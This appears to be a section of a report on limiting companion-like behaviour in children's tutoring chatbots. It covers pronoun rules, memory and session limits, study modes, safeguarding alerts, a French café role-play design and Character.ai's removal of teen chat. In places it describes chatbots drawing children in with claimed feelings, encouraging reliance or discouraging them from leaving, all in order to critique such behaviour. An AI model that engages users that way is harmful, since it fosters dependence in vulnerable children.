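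### Whether wording is the right target

Hills and Henkel doubt that rules about wording address the real safety problem. In their November 2026 podcast, they cite the four-week ChatGPT study, in which a more expressive voice did not lead to worse wellbeing than text, and the Google experiment on "I" and "the system". They acknowledge that both studies used adults. When Henkel and his colleagues built Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, they concentrated on keeping conversations on maths and passing worrying messages to an adult.

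Their objection is strong against a rule that covers only pronouns. The second version of the fractions lesson would satisfy that rule, and a company might well stop there because pronouns are the easiest thing to count. If a pupil writes that she is being hurt at home, an adult also needs to find out, and changing the chatbot's pronouns won't make that happen.

But the English standards cover much more than pronoun use. The Department for Education's rules on conversation prompts and alerts to staff resemble what Rori's makers did, and other clauses cover implied emotions and relationships. Neither study that Hills and Henkel cite tested removing lines like "I'll miss you". The ChatGPT study found only a correlation between dependence and believing that the chatbot shared one's emotions, but this gives a company more reason to remove claims of feeling than to remove "I think".

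## Limiting what the conversation can become

A tutor that never says "I" could still spend an evening asking a pupil about her quarrel with Maya. Companies can also limit the conversation itself, which interrupts the cycle of a child confiding, feeling understood and coming back. The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest and shows what each would do if a pupil mentioned the quarrel while working on fractions.

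| Limit | Step of the loop it interrupts | What happens to the remark about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the product is an AI | None directly, though it may weaken the feeling of being understood | A notice appears and the talk about Maya continues |
| No memory of personal talk | Remembering | The chatbot discusses Maya today but doesn't bring her up tomorrow |
| Session limit | Staying and coming back | The talk about Maya stops when time runs out |
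| Refusal and referral | Asking and validating | The tutor suggests an adult to talk to and returns to fractions |
| Separate modes | The slide from schoolwork to personal talk | The maths mode doesn't discuss Maya, and the pupil can't switch to general chat by herself |
| No chat box | Disclosure | She has nowhere to type it |

### Grading a chatbot from tool to companion

To limit a conversation, a company has to decide when it has gone too far. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) offers a way to describe this by grading a chatbot's behaviour on a scale from tool-like to relationship-like. The synthesis comes from Everyone.AI, an organisation concerned with AI and child development. It grades behaviour rather than types of product because a general assistant can become a companion in private.

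Everyone.AI developed the approach over about six months. It asked AI companies which decisions they found hardest, such as how human a persona should be and whether to cap the number of turns. The team consulted specialists in child development, mental health and children's rights, then ran a two-day workshop in which people from companies, charities and universities compared possible replies to teenagers' messages. In October 2025, the team discussed the approach at the Paris Peace Forum with participants from the French government, OpenAI, Google, UNICEF and others.

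In one workshop exercise, a teenager writes that a best friend gets jealous of other friends. In the tool-like reply, the chatbot suggests talking when both are calm and offers some words to use. In the relationship-like reply, it gives nearly the same advice, but adds "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age" and asks the teenager to report back so they can plan the next message together. Participants consistently judged the second reply riskier.

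Neugnot-Cerioli presents the two replies as giving the same advice but differing in how strongly they draw the teenager in. However, only the tool-like reply tells the teenager to talk to a trusted adult if stuck, and that difference alone could justify calling it safer. The judges were also workshop participants, and nobody measured how teenagers responded to either reply. The scale provides useful terms for comparing chatbots, but it doesn't show that making a chatbot more tool-like protects anyone.

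The participants agreed on seven limits for users under 18. A chatbot should not:

- be sexual or romantic
- encourage exclusive reliance on it
- blur the fact that it isn't human
- agree with everything
- give bold advice when it has little context
- respond to a disclosure such as self-harm without a clear route to human help
- discourage the user from leaving

They did not agree on how much empathy a chatbot should express, or whether it may use phrases such as "I want to help". The same phrase might be acceptable in a lesson but inappropriate when a teenager wants comfort, which supports giving different modes different rules. The framework covers ages 13 to 18, so the right limits for a nine-year-old are still undecided.

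### Reminders that nobody is there

Laws in New York and California already require some chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that such reminders may do nothing, or may even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. People who grow attached to chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a person. Some confide in a chatbot because it can't judge or tease them, so a reminder could encourage them to confide more, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could also make an isolated person feel lonelier, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

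Good evidence supports the claim that users already know they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which adults discussed public policies with a chatbot. Of those who saw no AI label, 98% still knew afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot, so almost none of them needed a label to know this.

Knowing that a chatbot is artificial doesn't always prevent attachment. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by 13-to-17-year-olds. Some people described guilt, obligation or grief over a companion they knew was artificial. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress and couldn't verify anyone's age, so the posts show that this happens but not how common it is.

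There is much less evidence that reminders cause distress. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo didn't test any reminders, and Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want other researchers to study the effects and find the best wording. They expect less harm when the conversation is less emotional, so a reminder beside a fractions exercise is probably safe.

Reminders may work better when they give people new information. In one of the Amsterdam experiments, children felt less close to a robot that told them what it lacked. In the experiment on policy discussions, telling adults that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. For a tutoring chatbot, "Your teacher can see what you type here" might be more useful than another reminder that it is an AI.

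### Limits on memory and time

If a product deletes personal details between sessions, the chatbot can't start the next lesson by asking about Maya. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that memory gives users a sense of a shared past, which helps make the relationship feel mutual, and they recommend letting users control what a companion remembers. Their interpretation of the posts is sensible, but they did not compare chatbots with and without memory. A child can also get around the deletion by repeating the details in a new session.

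Taking away a chatbot's memory may be harder on users than never offering it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines posts by people whose chatbots had changed or become unavailable. Those who saw the chatbot as a partner or relative tended to describe grief, while those who saw it as a tool mostly complained about the service. Other differences between the groups could explain some of this, but the pattern suggests that a company should set its limits before users become attached.

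A company may still have a conversation that its model can't recall. When Character.ai went bankrupt in October 2026, its users' chat histories became an asset for sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. The eventual sale excludes minors' accounts and data, according to *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (24matins, 2026). A tutor that stores no personal remarks avoids this problem, but if a pupil discloses abuse to it, the school's safeguarding lead will have no record to read.

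Session limits stop a child from chatting all evening, but the evidence for them is indirect. In the four-week ChatGPT study by Fang and colleagues, heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, perhaps because unhappy people chatted more. If so, a cap would shorten the chats without making users happier. Participants also chatted so little per day on average that a generous cap would have affected few of them. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that the Everyone.AI framework can't settle whether to limit turns, and suggests that such limits would matter less if chatbots had less emotional pull.

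A timer can also cut a pupil off one step from solving a problem, or as she explains that someone is hurting her. A tutoring chatbot could instead end the session when she finishes the exercises, and keep any safety message on the screen after the chat closes. Neither kind of limit stops her from opening a different chatbot.

### Keeping to maths and telling an adult

Rori, the maths tutor that Hills and Henkel describe, keeps to its subject and passes worrying messages to an adult. Pupils reach it through WhatsApp, which people normally use to talk to friends. The app does nothing to keep a pupil on maths, so the software behind the chat has to set the limits. A tutor like this interrupts the loop early because it doesn't ask what Maya did or agree that she was unfair.

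Henkel and his colleagues have also tested Rori with about 1,000 pupils in Ghana. Over eight months, pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week on top of normal lessons improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than pupils who had only the lessons. Some of that gain may come from the extra hour of maths each week rather than from Rori itself. Still, a chatbot can evidently be useful as a tutor without also being a confidant.

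A chatbot with a less warm tone still needs to be kept on the subject. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with adults over four weeks. Stronger relationship-seeking increased attachment, but people were comfortable sharing personal information with every version. Emotional conversations also deepened attachment, which is a reason to limit the subject as well as the tone.

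Software that passes worrying messages on to staff can raise mostly false alarms if such messages are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is worrying, and the software catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it would catch 90 worrying ones, miss ten, and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. Staff who receive that many false alarms may stop reading alerts carefully, but setting the software to flag fewer messages would make it miss more children.

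Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. The evidence is weak because it comes from a personal blog and involves only four accounts. But even occasional failures could be dangerous, since a parent who has switched on alerts may take silence to mean that all is well.

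An adult can also take part from the start. Kim and colleagues asked the five- and six-year-olds who had made up stories with Fluffo, the chatbot red panda, whom they would choose next time. Of the 20 who answered, ten wanted Fluffo and a parent together, six only Fluffo and three only the parent, while one didn't know.

Having a parent join in didn't make the conversation livelier, either. Children took turns with Fluffo less than a quarter as often as with a parent alone, and the rate was no higher when the parent joined the child and Fluffo. A researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the child heard it, which may have slowed the conversation. The brain recordings gave only a weak hint that a parent made Fluffo easier to understand. Kim and colleagues suggest short conversations in which parent and child discuss what the chatbot can and can't do. That would suit a five-year-old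 better than a 14-year-old who is using a chatbot because her parents aren't there.

### Teen modes and study modes

Modes let a company apply different rules to different users or activities. In August 2026 OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, which it says has extra safety protections, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company tries to enrol young users automatically, so they don't have to choose the stricter version themselves. By October Common Sense Media had tested it, found that it failed in five key areas and judged it an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Common Sense Media campaigns for tighter chatbot rules, but its verdict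 is still a reason not to treat a "teen" label as proof of safety.

Study modes address a different problem, the risk that the chatbot does the pupil's work. OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode, all launched in 2025, use questions and hints to lead students towards an answer. This should reduce that risk, but a chatbot can also ask guiding questions about a friendship. When OpenAI launched study mode, students could turn it on and off during a conversation, which is convenient for adults but lets a child who would rather chat switch it off.

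Controlled switching means someone other than the pupil decides when the pupil can change modes. A teacher might open a role play for one lesson, and the software would return everyone to ordinary exercises afterwards. Each mode should start a new conversation, because models can follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. The limits also have to apply to what the model can discuss, because changing only the colours and the title would still leave the pupil with an open-ended chatbot.

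### A French café

Role play is a difficult case because the pupil needs a character with something to say. In an invented example, a class of 13-year-olds in England is learning to order food in French. The teacher opens a café scene with three tasks: order a drink, ask about the soup and pay the bill.

| Stage | What the pupil sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A café background and a banner: "Role play. You are the customer. The waiter is a made-up character." She presses "Start". | She knows when the fiction begins |
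| Middle | The waiter recommends the soup in French and asks what she'd like to drink. The banner shows her tasks and the minutes left. | The character can say "I", but the script keeps to the café |
| End | When she has paid, or after eight minutes, the waiter says "Au revoir". The café disappears, and plain text lists two phrases to practise. | Nobody asks her to stay or come back |

Now suppose the waiter asks whether she would like anything else, and she types in French that she doesn't want to go home because her stepfather frightens her. She might be inventing a story for her customer, or she might be telling the truth in the safest way she can find. If the waiter offers to let her stay at the café, a real disclosure becomes part of the game. If the waiter asks again about dessert, she may conclude that nobody is interested. The software should instead close the scene and show a message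 in plain English:

> "The café scene has stopped. You wrote that you don't want to go home because your stepfather frightens you. If that's true, it's important, and you were right to tell someone. This program can't keep you safe. It has sent your message to Ms Ahmed, who is in charge of keeping pupils safe at your school. You can also call Childline free on 0800 1111 at any time. If you're in danger now, call 999."

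Two buttons appear below the message, "This is real" and "I was making it up". The alert goes to Ms Ahmed whichever the pupil presses, because a frightened child may take back what she said. It goes to the school because an automatic message to her home might reach the stepfather. The program doesn't ask what he did, since a trained adult can ask without suggesting answers to her.

This design can still fail. A beginner might misspell the French word for "afraid", and a filter tested only on correct French might miss it. Ms Ahmed might not see a Friday evening alert until Monday, which is why the message includes phone numbers. The teacher also needs to tell the class before the lesson that staff may read what they type. Otherwise the pupil may feel betrayed.

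### Removing the chat box

A fractions program doesn't need a conversation. It could show 1/2 + 1/3, accept a number, mark it and offer a "Hint" button. The pupil couldn't tell this program about Maya, so it would have nothing personal to validate or remember. The company could still use a language model to identify the mistake and write the next hint.

Some evidence suggests that children can learn without open-ended chat. The cartoon character Elinor helped young children learn science with only about ten prepared exchanges per episode. But a program with only buttons and number boxes has trouble identifying why a pupil made a mistake. If she writes 1/3 as 1/6, she may have guessed, or she may have changed the bottom number without changing the top. A tutor that can ask "How did you get 1/6?" is more likely to find out.

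If a program lets a learner explain her working in words, she can also use the text box to say that she wants to die. Any product that accepts written answers therefore needs a way to detect such messages and pass them on. A product that accepts only numbers should have a visible button for getting help from a person.

In October 2025 Character.ai announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, with further reductions to follow. After the removal, teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, but could not tell one about their day in open-ended chat. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes Stories, one of the replacements, as a visual format in which users choose how the characters and plot develop. eSafety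 notes that parents could see reports on their child's activity and time.

KnowTechie found both anger and relief among teenagers on Reddit, including one who was angry but glad that an addiction might end. A few posts can't show whether teenagers were better off afterwards or moved to other chatbots. The age limit depended on the company knowing who was under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's age checks the day after the announcement. A 15-year-old who passed as an adult would have kept access to the old chatbot and lost the protections for minors.

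Character.ai went bankrupt a year later, but this doesn't show that removing teen chat ruined the business. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and the company had also faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that a buyer has bid more than $32 million for the platform and that it will keep running. Character.ai's chief executive, Colin Adams, says the new owner is committed to upholding safety standards. But a new owner can lift a limit like this one wherever the law doesn't require it.

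### The child with nobody else to tell

These limits could discourage the children who most need to talk. A pupil who types "I hate my life" and gets another fractions question in reply may not try to tell anyone again. Some of the vulnerable children in the Internet Matters survey used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to, and many of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed describe companion chatbots as a source of comfort. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a review of earlier trials in which conversational programs showed some potential to reduce depression and distress, although the trials were short and their results varied.

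Supporters of limits can answer that a good tutor would instead acknowledge what she wrote and direct her to a person who can help, as the café program does. They can also point out that chatbots are unreliable confidants. Neugnot-Cerioli cites tests in which consumer chatbots had inconsistent safeguards when responding to adolescents in a health crisis. Companion products were a particular concern. A maths tutor's makers are even less likely to have prepared it for such a conversation.

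This answer is convincing only if there is someone who will listen. A name on a screen is little help to a pupil whose school has nobody with time, or who has already told an adult and been ignored. Alerts may also put some teenagers off confiding at all. A company could reduce that problem by letting pupils decide whether to pass on an everyday worry, such as the quarrel with Maya, and alerting staff without permission only when there are signs of danger. Pupils would need to know this before they started typing.

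A pupil may need several messages to reach the real problem, so some would still reasonably want the tutor to listen for a while before suggesting someone else. But the tutor would then question and sympathise for longer, which is how the loop begins. Researchers could compare an immediate referral with one that comes after several supportive replies, and count how many pupils in each group go on to speak to an adult. Until they do, a brief acknowledgement followed by a referral is the safer choice for a maths tutor, provided that somebody at the school reads the alerts.
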